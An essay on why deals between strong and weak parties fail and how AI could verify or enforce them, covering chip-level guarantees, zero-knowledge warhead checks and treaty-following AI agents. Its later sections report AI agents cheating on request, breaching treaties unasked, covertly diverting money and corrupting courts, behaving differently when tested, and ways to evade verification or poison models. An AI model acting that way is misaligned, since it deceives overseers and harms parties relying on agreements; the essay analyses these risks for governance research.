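# AI Verification and Enforcement of Promises Between Strong and Weak Parties

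## Why do deals between strong and weak parties break down?

In bargaining theory, a commitment problem arises when a deal that all sides prefer to conflict fails because one side will later have both the power and a reason to break it. Political scientists use the idea to explain why states that understand each other well still go to war, and economists use it to explain why rulers keep institutions that make their own countries poor. Very capable AI could make promises harder to believe by shifting power between states or groups very quickly, but it could also make them easier to believe by helping the parties monitor each other and enforce their agreements.

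Deals between unequal parties differ in how much they leave to the weaker one. An inclusive deal gives weaker parties a lasting share of resources, decision-making, or both. For example, a treaty might give a small state a fixed fraction of the income from a shared gas field, or a veto over drilling. A one-sided deal leaves the weaker party with little more than its outside option, which is what it can expect to get without a deal. For a state in a serious dispute, the outside option is usually what it can expect to win by going to war. For a farmer under a greedy ruler, it may be what she can grow out of sight of the tax collector. The surplus is the parties' combined gain from a deal, compared with their outside options.

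Verification means finding out whether a party is doing what it agreed to do, and enforcement means preventing or punishing a breach. A court enforces a debt when it seizes the debtor's house. Inspectors can verify an arms treaty by counting missiles even if no court can enforce it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something in the future, and calls it credible when adversaries believe the pledge will hold. Game theorists are stricter, requiring that adversaries believe this because keeping the pledge will be rational when the time comes. Promises are hardest to make credible when one party has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others and keep doing so, because that party has no one to fear if it breaks its word.

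### Two reasons why bargaining fails

War wastes part of what the parties are fighting over, so both could do better by settling. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to do so. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1, and the first would win a war with probability p. Whoever wins, fighting causes a loss of c₁ to the first state and c₂ to the second. The first state then prefers any share larger than p − c₁ to fighting, and the second prefers any settlement that leaves the first with less than p + c₂. If the odds are even and each side's loss is a tenth of the territory's value, both prefer any division that gives the first state between 40% and 60% to war. This range is as wide as the two losses combined, so a deal that both prefer exists whenever war causes some loss.

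One reason is hidden information. Leaders know things about their own forces and resolve that rivals do not, and they have an incentive to bluff. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Japanese intelligence had given Tokyo a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia. The Tsar's advisers thought Japan would not dare to attack and saw no need for real concessions, despite Japan's repeated offers. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced how good its army was, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. An inspector whom both sides trusted might have helped, but revealing war plans would still have been a problem.

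The other reason is the commitment problem, which can arise even when both sides have complete information. Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back without risk to himself, but would rather they both live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, they may be unable to agree to leave each other alone, because neither can bind himself not to shoot when the other turns round. People keep many ordinary bargains because they expect to deal with each other again, but that doesn't help here because a dead victim can't retaliate.

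His historical case is Austria and Russia before 1914. Russian military power was growing, and leaders in Vienna and Berlin feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might well have wished to promise moderation there in order to avoid an attack while it was still relatively weak. The promise would have been worthless. Fearon explicitly sets aside the difficulty of monitoring it: once Russia had grown, Austria would have had no choice but to put up with a somewhat more aggressive policy, and so Russia would have been drawn to pursue one. A perfect inspector could have sent Vienna an accurate report of every breach, and Vienna could have filed it. On this account a declining state does not attack because it expects an invasion later. It attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept. (Fearon does not think this logic produced the First World War by itself, only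 that it made Berlin much readier to risk one.)

Fearon allowed in principle for a third cause, an indivisible prize such as a throne. The political scientist Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that this is also a commitment problem. Two claimants could avoid fighting by drawing lots, with the odds weighted to match their chances in a war, but nothing would hold the loser to the result. Powell compares this with arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway.

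So better inspection alone cannot solve a commitment problem, because a party may benefit from breaking a deal even when the breach is visible. However, Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, which a state can choose not to make. In their model, when rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace holds. When investments can go undetected, a state may be tempted to present its new strength as a fait accompli, and its rival may strike without conclusive evidence.

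Building an advanced AI system is also a choice, so this result suggests that verification can be useful. But in the model, the threat of war keeps the peace, and the rival uses inspection to decide when to carry it out. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that either might take the risk if the alternative were a rival with a decisive strategic advantage. Transparency therefore helps to the extent that somebody is willing and able to act on what it reveals.

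### How a shift in power destroys a deal

Powell found a single mechanism behind several kinds of commitment problem. Two parties divide a stream of benefits over time but cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Either can use force to lock in an expected share, which destroys part of the stream. The share each could lock in changes as power shifts, and if the change is large and quick enough, they fight, even with complete information.

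Suppose a resource yields 1 unit a year, and two sides, A and B, both value a unit next year at 0.9 of a unit today. The whole stream is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. A war would destroy a fifth of that, and the winner would take the remaining 8. A is strong today and would win with probability 0.7, but B is gaining strength so fast that A's chance will fall to 0.1 by next year.

| | A's chance of winning | Value of fighting to A | Value of fighting to B |
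|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 0.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Next year | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 |

B wants to avoid a war this year and must offer A at least 5.6 to do so, because that is what A would get by fighting now. B can believably offer all of this year's yield, which is 1. From next year on, B will be the strong side and can dictate terms, so A can expect only the 0.8 it could still extract by fighting. That is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 today. B's best believable offer is therefore 1.72, so A fights.

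That calculation follows Fearon in letting the risen side set the terms. Powell sets a higher ceiling on what B can believably promise, because he assumes only that B will not accept less than it could get by force. Next year that is 7.2, which leaves at most 2.8 for A, so the ceiling is 1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.52. This is still too low to stop A from fighting. Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the surplus. Here the shift is B's discounted fighting value next year minus its fighting value today, or 0.9 × 7.2 − 2.4 = 4.08. The surplus is the 10 available minus the 8 that the two sides could secure by war, which is 2.

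The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose A's chance of winning fell from 0.7 to 0.1 over twelve years, by five percentage points a year. B could then buy A off year by year. A payment of 0.92 in the first year would be enough, because A would be nearly as strong the next year and could still protect its own interests. The necessary payments would shrink after that. B would never have to promise more than it would later want to give, so the two sides could avoid war without an outside enforcer. If the change came all at once, one year's yield would be too small to compensate A, and only a promise about later years would be enough.

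If something could enforce promises, A would accept any permanent share worth more than 5.6, and B any share worth more than 2.4, so both would prefer any split that gives A between 56% and 76% of the yield over war. At 66%, each side is better off by 1 than it would be after a war. B therefore gains as much from enforcement as A does, even though B is the side whose promise nobody believes, and at the outset B would want its promise to be binding.

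A year later, B would gain by breaking the 66% deal. Its share under the deal is worth 3.4, but if it were free to dictate terms it could take 9.2. The gain of 5.8 is more than half the value of the resource, and B could break the deal openly. An enforcer would have to outweigh that gain or physically block B from taking it. Enforcement also couldn't cost more than 2 over its lifetime without using up the surplus. Powell discusses a related worry about deterrence, where the cost of staying armed forever can make war look cheaper. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "either drive us to war" or produce some form of dictatorship.

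This may only partly carry over to the real world, because the numbers are extreme and the model assumes both sides know exactly how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops this assumption and has states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in its model, but fewer than standard models predict. Sudden shifts are also uncommon. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, describes large and rapid shifts from economic growth alone as rare.

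AI might make them less rare. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI systems improves the next and one country quickly reaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). They also give reasons for doubt. New ideas still have to go through procurement and production, espionage might make any lead short-lived, and Fearon himself has argued that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Patell and Guest are also unsure that AI could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could tolerate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* is more confident, and puts the chance of such an advantage above one half for a country that develops superintelligence alone.

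I don't think the mechanism depends on settling this disagreement. Governments act on what they expect, so a rival that only fears a sudden shift still has some of the same reasons to strike early. Fearon's model also holds motives fixed, but Patell and Guest point out that a country's leaders change, and so do their aims, perhaps especially once dominance comes within reach. Even if a rival could confirm that today's leaders mean what they promise, it would learn little about what their successors will want.

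### Rulers who cannot sell their power

The same difficulty arises inside countries. The Coase theorem holds that when property rights are clear and bargaining is costless, people will bargain their way to the outcome that produces the most value, regardless of who owned what at the start. Applied to politics, this would imply that societies end up with good policies regardless of who holds power, because those who gain from a reform can pay off those who lose. For example, citizens could buy out a dictator who was ruining the economy and still be better off.

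Acemoglu (2002) argues in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* that such deals fail because no one can enforce them. The state enforces private contracts, but no one enforces a contract to which the state is a party. A ruler who stays in office cannot bind himself not to use his power later. If he steps down in return for a pension, the citizens cannot bind themselves to keep paying it, because he, like side A a year later, no longer has the power to make them pay.

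Acemoglu models this problem. Citizens can produce for the market, where the ruler can take everything, or use an inferior technology that he cannot tax. They invest first, and he sets the tax afterwards. If neither side can make a binding promise and past conduct carries no consequences, he takes everything they produce for the market. The citizens foresee this and use the inferior technology, so the ruler gets only the income from natural resources. Both sides would be better off if he left office in return for a yearly payment slightly above that income, but neither can rely on the other, so the country stays poor.

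A binding promise from either side would end the waste. If the ruler could bind himself to a fixed tax, he could stay in power and the citizens would invest fully, because they would keep everything above the tax. If the citizens could bind themselves to pay the pension, he could step down. Production is the same in both cases, however the two sides divide the gains. The ruler receives his resource income plus a fraction of the surplus that depends on his bargaining power. If he has all the bargaining power, the citizens get exactly what they could have made with the inferior technology. So enforcement can make a society efficient and still leave it with a one-sided deal. Whether enforceable promises tend to win the weaker party better terms is a separate question.

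Korea illustrates what may be at stake. Acemoglu cites estimates that income per head was about $770 in both North and South in 1950, and that half a century later it was $12,152 in the South and $1,183 in the North. He attributes the persistence of the North's institutions to leaders who knew the system harmed the population but kept it because it served them. The extra income from closing that gap could fund a comfortable retirement for the whole leadership, but it is unclear who could guarantee it to them after they had handed over the army.

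Rulers and citizens have some remedies. They deal with each other repeatedly, and Acemoglu allows that the threat of future punishment can support some promises. If a ruler seizes one harvest, for example, citizens may put the next one out of his reach. This works only while the injured party can still retaliate, and a sudden shift in power takes that ability away. Another remedy is to reduce the shift by sharing power, which can take the place of a promise that nobody would believe. Fearon notes that a rising state may have an incentive to give up or limit some sources of its new strength so that others do not attack it, and that in classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains.

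All these cases lack a third party strong enough to hold both sides to their word. Rendall and colleagues suggest that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, might enable countries to make binding commitments, and they expect this to create openings for coercion as well as cooperation. Can AI supply the missing enforcement? If it can, would it benefit weaker parties, who could hold the strong to generous terms, or the strong, who could make one-sided terms permanent?

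## What could advanced AI verify that human inspectors cannot?

No AI system could uphold a deal without verification, because an enforcer can act only on breaches it knows about. Verification does not solve a commitment problem by itself, since a strong enough party can break a deal openly. The parties may want to verify each other's actions, such as whether one is training a new AI system, and each other's capabilities, such as how many warheads or AI chips one has. If a party hands decisions over to AI systems, the others may also want to verify how those systems will behave.

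Nuclear inspectors can often infer what a state is doing from what it holds, because a bomb needs uranium enriched far beyond the level a power station needs. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, point out that inspectors cannot do the same with AI chips. Computations leave no physical trace, so an inspector visiting a data centre cannot tell whether a chip ran a permitted job or a forbidden one. Timing the visits is also hard. Nuclear inspectors can work from an estimate of how long a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon, but nobody can yet predict AI progress well enough to make a similar estimate.

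### Why more inspection can rule out a deal

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that states often refuse to give inspectors more access because inspections that reveal enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to help an attacker. In the paper's model, state B might arm in secret and state A might monitor it. B will cheat unless A has a good enough chance of catching it. But B will refuse monitoring if A would learn so much that attacking becomes better for A than keeping the deal.

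An example with invented numbers shows how the two requirements interact. As in the earlier example, the two sides share a stream worth 10, and a unit next year is worth 0.9 today. War now is worth 5 to A and 3 to B, so a deal saves 2. Each year B can spend 0.1 on a secret weapons programme that has a 30% chance of success, and success would raise the value of war to B from 3 to 7. A year of cheating gains B 0.9 × 0.3 × (7 − 3) − 0.1 = 0.98 compared with being caught and punished.

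B also risks losing its reward for complying, which is at most the whole saving of 2. B loses the reward if the programme succeeds, since everyone then sees the new weapons, or if A detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. If A's chance of detecting it is t, B's expected loss is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7t) × 2. This loss outweighs the gain only if t is at least about 35%, or a little more once visits have strengthened A's position.

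B could also expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 0.9 × (0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 3) − 0.1 = 3.68 to it. A could attack next year using what its inspectors had learned. A deal has to give each side at least as much as these alternatives. The 10 available is enough for both only if a war fought with the inspectors' findings is worth no more than about 5.9 to A.

| What A can see | Chance of catching B | Value to A of a war using what it learned | Result |
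|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images only | 20% | 5.0 | No deal, because B would cheat |
| Visits to agreed sites | 60% | 5.4 | A deal is possible |
| Visits anywhere at any time | 95% | 6.5 | No deal, because A would attack |

If every inspection good enough to catch B also raised A's fighting value above 5.9, no level of inspection would work. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections gave A no military advantage, some imperfect level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This assumes that A can still respond to a breach as well as it could have without a deal. The trade-off therefore comes from a separate commitment problem, which is that A cannot credibly promise not to use what its inspectors see.

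Iraq, for example, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Most of the trouble concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

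Weak states can have another reason to refuse inspections, which is that inspections would expose their weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because its stocks were so low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have given France reason to doubt Britain's guarantee against a German attack.

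American and Soviet negotiators found a way around the problem in the 1980s, while discussing a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept its own proposal. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing technical details of permitted missiles.

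An AI inspector could extend this from one factory gate to a whole arsenal. It could read every maintenance log and watch every camera, but report only "compliant" or "not compliant". In the table, A would then have its 95% chance of catching B while its fighting value stayed at 5. Coe and Vaynman consider a third-party monitor that works like this, and warn that both sides would have to trust it. One side might fear that the monitor would cover up cheating, and the other that its enemy would infiltrate the monitor, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq. Human inspectors remember what they have seen, so both sides have to rely on their discretion. Software could run on a sealed machine that has a single output and erases its records afterward, and both sides could examine the machine beforehand.

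The parties would still need to agree on the questions in advance. If A could keep asking new ones (more than 40 missiles? more than 50?), the one-word answers would soon reveal the number. A bare verdict of "not compliant" is also weak evidence for allies or a court, since the accused will say the machine is wrong.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear engineers have worked on a small version of this problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead, and the owner wants to keep the design secret. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that measures the object in full but shows only a green or a red light. The owner has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector that the light reflects a real measurement, even though the device has probably been kept in the owner's building. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New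 Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* proposes a system that never measures the secret information.

The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, suppose Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that both hold the same number, without revealing the number.

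1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets.
2. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them. If every pair matches, he can be fairly confident about the tenth, although he does not know how many marbles it holds.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair.
4. Bob counts both buckets. If the totals match, so did the bags, and the random number hides how many marbles came from them.

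If Alice had rigged one pair to hide a difference, Bob would have left exactly that pair uncounted only one time in ten.

With warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a version built in the laboratory. Out of the inspector's sight, the owner loads a set of detectors with the negative of the image that a genuine item would produce. A neutron beam passing through the item then adds the item's actual image. If the item is genuine, the negative and the image add up to the same total on every detector, apart from random noise. The inspector could have predicted that total, so he learns nothing else about the item. A fake leaves a pattern across the detectors. The inspector also decides at random which detectors to use on a trusted reference warhead and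 which on the items under test. An owner who loads a special negative to match a fake therefore risks having it used on the reference warhead, where the mismatch would show.

The test objects were arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes. The genuine arrangement gave a flat result, and three of the four fakes stood out clearly. The fourth, with one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was borderline (p = 0.013). Philippe and colleagues calculate that with ten items and a 10% chance that a mismatched test misses a fake, a cheating owner would escape one round of inspection 19% of the time. More rounds would reduce that chance to whatever level the parties wanted.

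The experiment used no plutonium. A real inspection would need at least one warhead that everybody accepts as genuine, perhaps one taken from a missile the inspector chooses. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) supports the method with calculations in which an owner has removed material from the test object. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, a later paper on using neural networks for the same job, still describes the best protocol as an open problem.

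An AI inspector that reads everything and reports one word is an information barrier, not a zero-knowledge proof, because the secrets are inside the machine. It therefore has the old problem of getting the owner and the inspecting party to trust it at the same time. Cryptographers can prove some facts about a computation in zero knowledge, but *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, published by the American think tank IFP, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

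### Putting the inspector on the chip

A cheaper option is to build inspection into the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design called flexHEG, which adds two components to an AI chip.

The guarantee processor is a small computer that monitors the chip. In the more robust design, it sits on the chip's data path, for example in place of the component that connects the chip to the network, so it can verify the chip's work without anyone trusting the chip's internals. Suppose a treaty caps the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The processors on thousands of chips would each count their chip's operations, combine the counts over encrypted links, and sign a statement that the total stayed under the cap. The developer would not have to reveal the model or its training data.

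The secure enclosure protects the equipment against physical tampering, and how strong it must be depends on the promise. For verifying past conduct, it is enough that tampering leaves marks, because a state could not open a large number of enclosures without someone noticing. For a promise about future conduct, the enclosure must permanently disable the chip before an intruder can bypass the rules, because a state that no longer minds getting caught could otherwise break the enclosures open and use the chips as it liked.

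According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), such a system could prove how much computation a training run used, which data went into it (by comparing digital fingerprints), and which techniques the developer applied. By accounting for everything a chip did, it could also prove that the chip did nothing else. The same processor could also block work. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse give the examples of a run that exceeds the agreed limit and one that continues before the model has passed a required test. A quorum of the parties could update the rules as the technology changed.

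No one has built a complete system yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEGs as conceptual. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and placed flexHEGs in the category "requires R&D", meaning the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Mechanisms ready today include on-site inspections, power monitoring and cloud providers' billing records. The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most are the least mature. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can already certify some facts about the software it runs. However, the implementations that Ansari reviewed did not work across several chips at once, and training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands.

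Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027. They roughly estimated that chips with built-in flexHEGs would displace other chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Adding the components to existing chips would be faster, though probably less secure. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), offers a cruder solution for the meantime. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance about what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off. This is easier to verify than what the chips are computing, but the owner loses all the legitimate uses of its chips.

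### Secret sites, future behaviour and later changes

A guarantee processor can report only on the chip it is attached to. Likewise, a zero-knowledge test can show that an inspected warhead is genuine, but not whether others are hidden elsewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden chips is the part of an AI treaty most likely to fail first as violations come to require less computing power.

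Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one H100 chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for such a small building, so satellites can usually pick it out. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owners were actively hiding them. Public records connect 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

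Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, the conditions under which arms control has worked before. That is plausible as long as such a project needs enormous data centres, but as algorithms improve, the same capability needs less hardware and the project becomes harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten see more hope in monitoring chip production. A handful of companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so a treaty could track every new chip from the start, and inspectors would need to search for hidden stocks only when the treaty began.

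Hardware can certify which model ran and which tests it passed, but this doesn't establish how the model will behave, because tests only sample the situations it will meet. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

Changes made after training also make verification harder. Ansari notes that developers can enhance a trained model by fine-tuning, a short round of further training that may stay below a treaty's reporting threshold. A digital fingerprint can show that the running model is the one inspectors tested, and a guarantee processor could block any other. But the owner can freely change any copy it has on unmonitored chips. This matters for treaty-following AI agents, which obey their owner unless an order would breach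 a designated treaty, because other states need to know that the agents in use are the ones they examined.

AI could make parts of this easier by writing machine-checkable proofs that a program has a stated property. Such proofs have traditionally taken experts years. Verifying seL4, an open operating system core that flexHEG's designers would consider building on, took 20 person-years. If AI greatly reduces that work, engineers could rule out whole classes of error in a guarantee processor's software. However, a proof covers only properties that someone has stated exactly. Engineers can state exactly that a program never writes outside its own memory, but nobody knows how to state "this model will never help its owner evade the treaty" in a form that a computer could check.

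AI could also undermine verification. FlexHEGs would rely on digital signatures, and a state that secretly used AI to find a mathematical weakness in the signature method might be able to forge a report of compliance. Ansari warns that if a chip's cryptography is fixed in hardware, replacing a broken method means replacing the chip.

### When the strong party builds the inspector

The state with the best AI is the most likely to find such a weakness. It is also likely to have designed the inspection equipment, and a weaker state may be unable to tell whether that equipment works as promised. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two American encryption standards. Flaws in a physical enclosure could be even harder to spot, because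 designing physical defences is a less established science than cryptography.

Superhuman AI would help hide violations as well as detect them. Ansari cites software that recognises AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but that test used cooperative data centres, and no one has systematically tested the software against an owner who disguises the work. A strong state could use its best models to design the disguise. Clever design helps less in hiding some evidence, such as the heat that a large data centre must release. A weak state would do better to rely on such evidence than to pit its software against its rival's.

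One remedy is to publish the design so that anyone can look for flaws. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states should develop it together and justify every choice, which would make it harder to hide a flaw. But the factory might not follow the published design, so a weak state could pick finished devices at random and take them apart. If 1% of a large batch were rigged, a sample of 300 would include at least one rigged device about 95% of the time. The state would still need the skill to recognise it, and sampling would not protect against a flaw in the design itself, because every device would have it.

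Another approach is to use several independent inspectors. Aarne and Petrie describe a chip with two guarantee processors, each made by a different bloc, which locks down if their outputs disagree. They think this might raise the overhead from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Each bloc would need to trust only its own processor and the part that compares the outputs, which could perhaps be protected by nested enclosures made by different blocs. Countries outside the two blocs could rely on the system as long as they trust the blocs not to collude. This works well between two great powers, but a small state making a deal with a large one usually cannot manufacture advanced chips. It would have to rely on a processor made by its partner's rival, and the two large states may have a common interest in keeping small ones weak.

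AI advisers could supply some of the expertise that small states lack. A small state could ask a capable model to search an open design for hidden flaws or to explain what a proposed rule would allow. However, the model might come from a company in the stronger state, and it might be less capable than the models the stronger state keeps private. The small state would then miss any flaw that only the private models could find.

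The weak party is better off when checking is much easier than cheating. Bob only needs to choose buckets at random and count marbles, however clever Alice is. Philippe and colleagues chose non-electronic detectors partly for this reason, and their protocol lets the inspector take spare detectors home to test. Machine-checked proofs have a similar advantage, because a fairly simple program can check a proof that took a very capable AI to find. A weak state with enough bargaining power could therefore make the strong state do the difficult work, by refusing to sign until the strong state supplies a proof that the inspector's software meets an agreed specification.

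## How could AI systems hold a state or company to its promise?

Suppose a strong state expects its machines to be mining asteroids and collecting sunlight in space within a decade. It promises a weak state 10% of what they gather each year, permanently, if the weak state stays out of a rival alliance now. By the time the first payment is due, the weak state has already given up what it had to offer, and it can do little about a breach except complain. In this example, the machines gather resources worth 100 a year, so the strong state owes 10.

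AI could help in at least four ways. The strong state's own AI agents could refuse to break the promise. Automated systems could penalize a breach. The two states could build an AI-run force to police them both. Or they could build a single AI to gather and divide the resources, and make delivering the weak state's share one of the AI's goals.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Governments and companies act through agents, who until recently were all people. An order to break a treaty has to pass through officials who may refuse, stall, or talk to the press. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that AI agents could remove this check. It calls agents "henchmen" if they are loyal to their owner but willing to break the law for it. Henchmen have no careers or foreign bank accounts to lose, and they are less likely than officials to leak. In experiments the paper cites, AI agents complied with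 requests to cheat far more often than human agents did. A henchman may also breach a treaty without being asked, if it judges that this would help its owner. Other states can't tell whether anyone ordered the breach, so even an honest government would have trouble proving its good faith.

O'Keefe had earlier made a similar point about companies. Suppose two leading AI developers, X and Y, consider an agreement to share the profits from advanced AI if both adopt common safety measures, so that neither has to race. Y has an AI agent whose goal is to maximise the value of Y's shares. That agent could create a second agent that secretly earns money and mails cheques directly to Y's shareholders. The money would never pass through Y, so X would struggle to claim its part even if it discovered the scheme. Y's agent might also corrupt the courts that would hear X's claim. X can foresee these risks,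 so it probably won't sign the agreement.

O'Keefe's remedy is for both companies to use only law-following agents, instruct them to treat the agreement as binding, and let a neutral inspector check them confidentially. Two of his suggested terms would especially help a weaker party: ambiguities would be resolved in favour of tighter limits on the agents, and in a dispute neither side could use AI that was unavailable to the other.

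*Treaty-Following AI* extends the idea to states, with agents that refuse only those orders that would breach a designated treaty. Suppose the strong state's space ministry tells such an agent to register a new mine to a company outside the shared accounts. The agent might then work through these steps:

1. It notices that the order could reduce what the weak state receives.
2. It finds the clause that defines shared resources and considers the plausible readings.
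3. If the text doesn't settle the matter, it consults related law or the rulings of a tribunal named in the treaty.
4. It estimates how likely the registration is to be a breach, and compares that with the legal risk the treaty allows.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses, and may suggest a lawful alternative.

Refusal works better for preventing forbidden acts than for getting debts paid. If the ministry never orders the yearly transfer, the agent has no order to refuse. The treaty could therefore forbid agents to operate any mine while a payment is overdue. The strong state would then have to pay, leave its mines idle, or find someone else to run them.

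**Who decides what the treaty means?** The 10% promise leaves many questions open, such as whether sunlight counts as a resource and whether the weak state gets a tenth of everything gathered or a tenth of what is left after costs. If the resources gathered are worth 100 and costs are 80, the weak state gets 10 under the first reading and 2 under the second.

By default, an agent would apply the customary rules set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under these rules, it must read the words in good faith and in their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and consider how the parties have applied the treaty since signing. More than one reading may still be possible. A neutral judge would look for the best one, while a government's lawyers often pick the most favourable one they can defend. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that states are unlikely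 to deploy agents that ignore their interests completely, so the two sides' agents may reach different answers.

The evidence can also be corrupted. The paper describes a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. A strong state could similarly flood the internet with documents suggesting that everyone had always understood "resources" to mean profit.

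The parties can avoid some of these problems by defining key terms in the treaty and naming a tribunal whose rulings are final. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases in advance, giving the agents precedents to follow. This keeps the final decisions with people, but it also creates an incentive to capture the tribunal.

It is probably harder to know whether an AI agent's stated reasons are its real ones than to give it enough legal skill. AI-written submissions entered anonymously in a leading international law competition in 2025 received average to superior scores, although the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. But the legal scholars Deeks and Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary law and then fail to use it. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the parties might settle for testing agents until both sides accept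 their conclusions, however the agents reach them, though good test results don't guarantee how an agent will behave later.

A treaty-following agent can refuse an order, but it can't stop its owner from giving the order to another agent. The strong state could run unrestricted agents in a hidden data centre, or use agents that nominally belong to a private company. It could replace its agents with a newer generation not trained to follow the treaty, or split a breach into small tasks so that each agent concludes its own part is legal.

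A treaty could close some of these gaps by covering every agent on a state's territory, including private ones. It could also require agents that do AI research to ensure that their successors follow the treaty. However, this would give the researching agents extensive access to and authority over their successors, which would be dangerous if the researching agents had gone wrong. Another option is to make agents connect regularly to a certified server that audits their legal judgments. All these measures depend on the other side being able to check which agents are running, which requires inspections and hardware guarantees.

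The weak state would at least notice a missing payment quickly, and a mining industry would be harder to run from a secret site than a cyberattack. Treaty-following agents could therefore make a breach slow and expensive if they run most of the strong state's space industry. But they would offer little protection once the strong state had enough unrestricted agents, or enough willing people, to take over the industry.

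Companies can't sign treaties, but they could write common rules into the specifications that govern their agents' behaviour. *Treaty-Following AI* gives the example of a shared ban on corporate espionage.

### Systems that punish a breach automatically

A threat to punish a breach can be as hard to believe as a promise to pay, because carrying it out after the breach may only cause more harm. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) suggests handing the decision to AI systems that would retaliate even when retaliating no longer made sense. It compares this to the "Dead Hand", the Soviet system designed to make nuclear retaliation possible even after a strike had killed the country's leaders. An AI system could be much less crude, because it could respond to a small breach with a small penalty.

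Each side could also install a system that penalises that side for breaking its promise. This seems more useful to a weak state, whose strength limits how far it can retaliate. The strong state's self-penalty falls on its own assets, so the penalty can grow as the state does. In the space agreement, an AI system might be able to disable some of the strong state's launch sites and orbital power stations if that state failed to pay.

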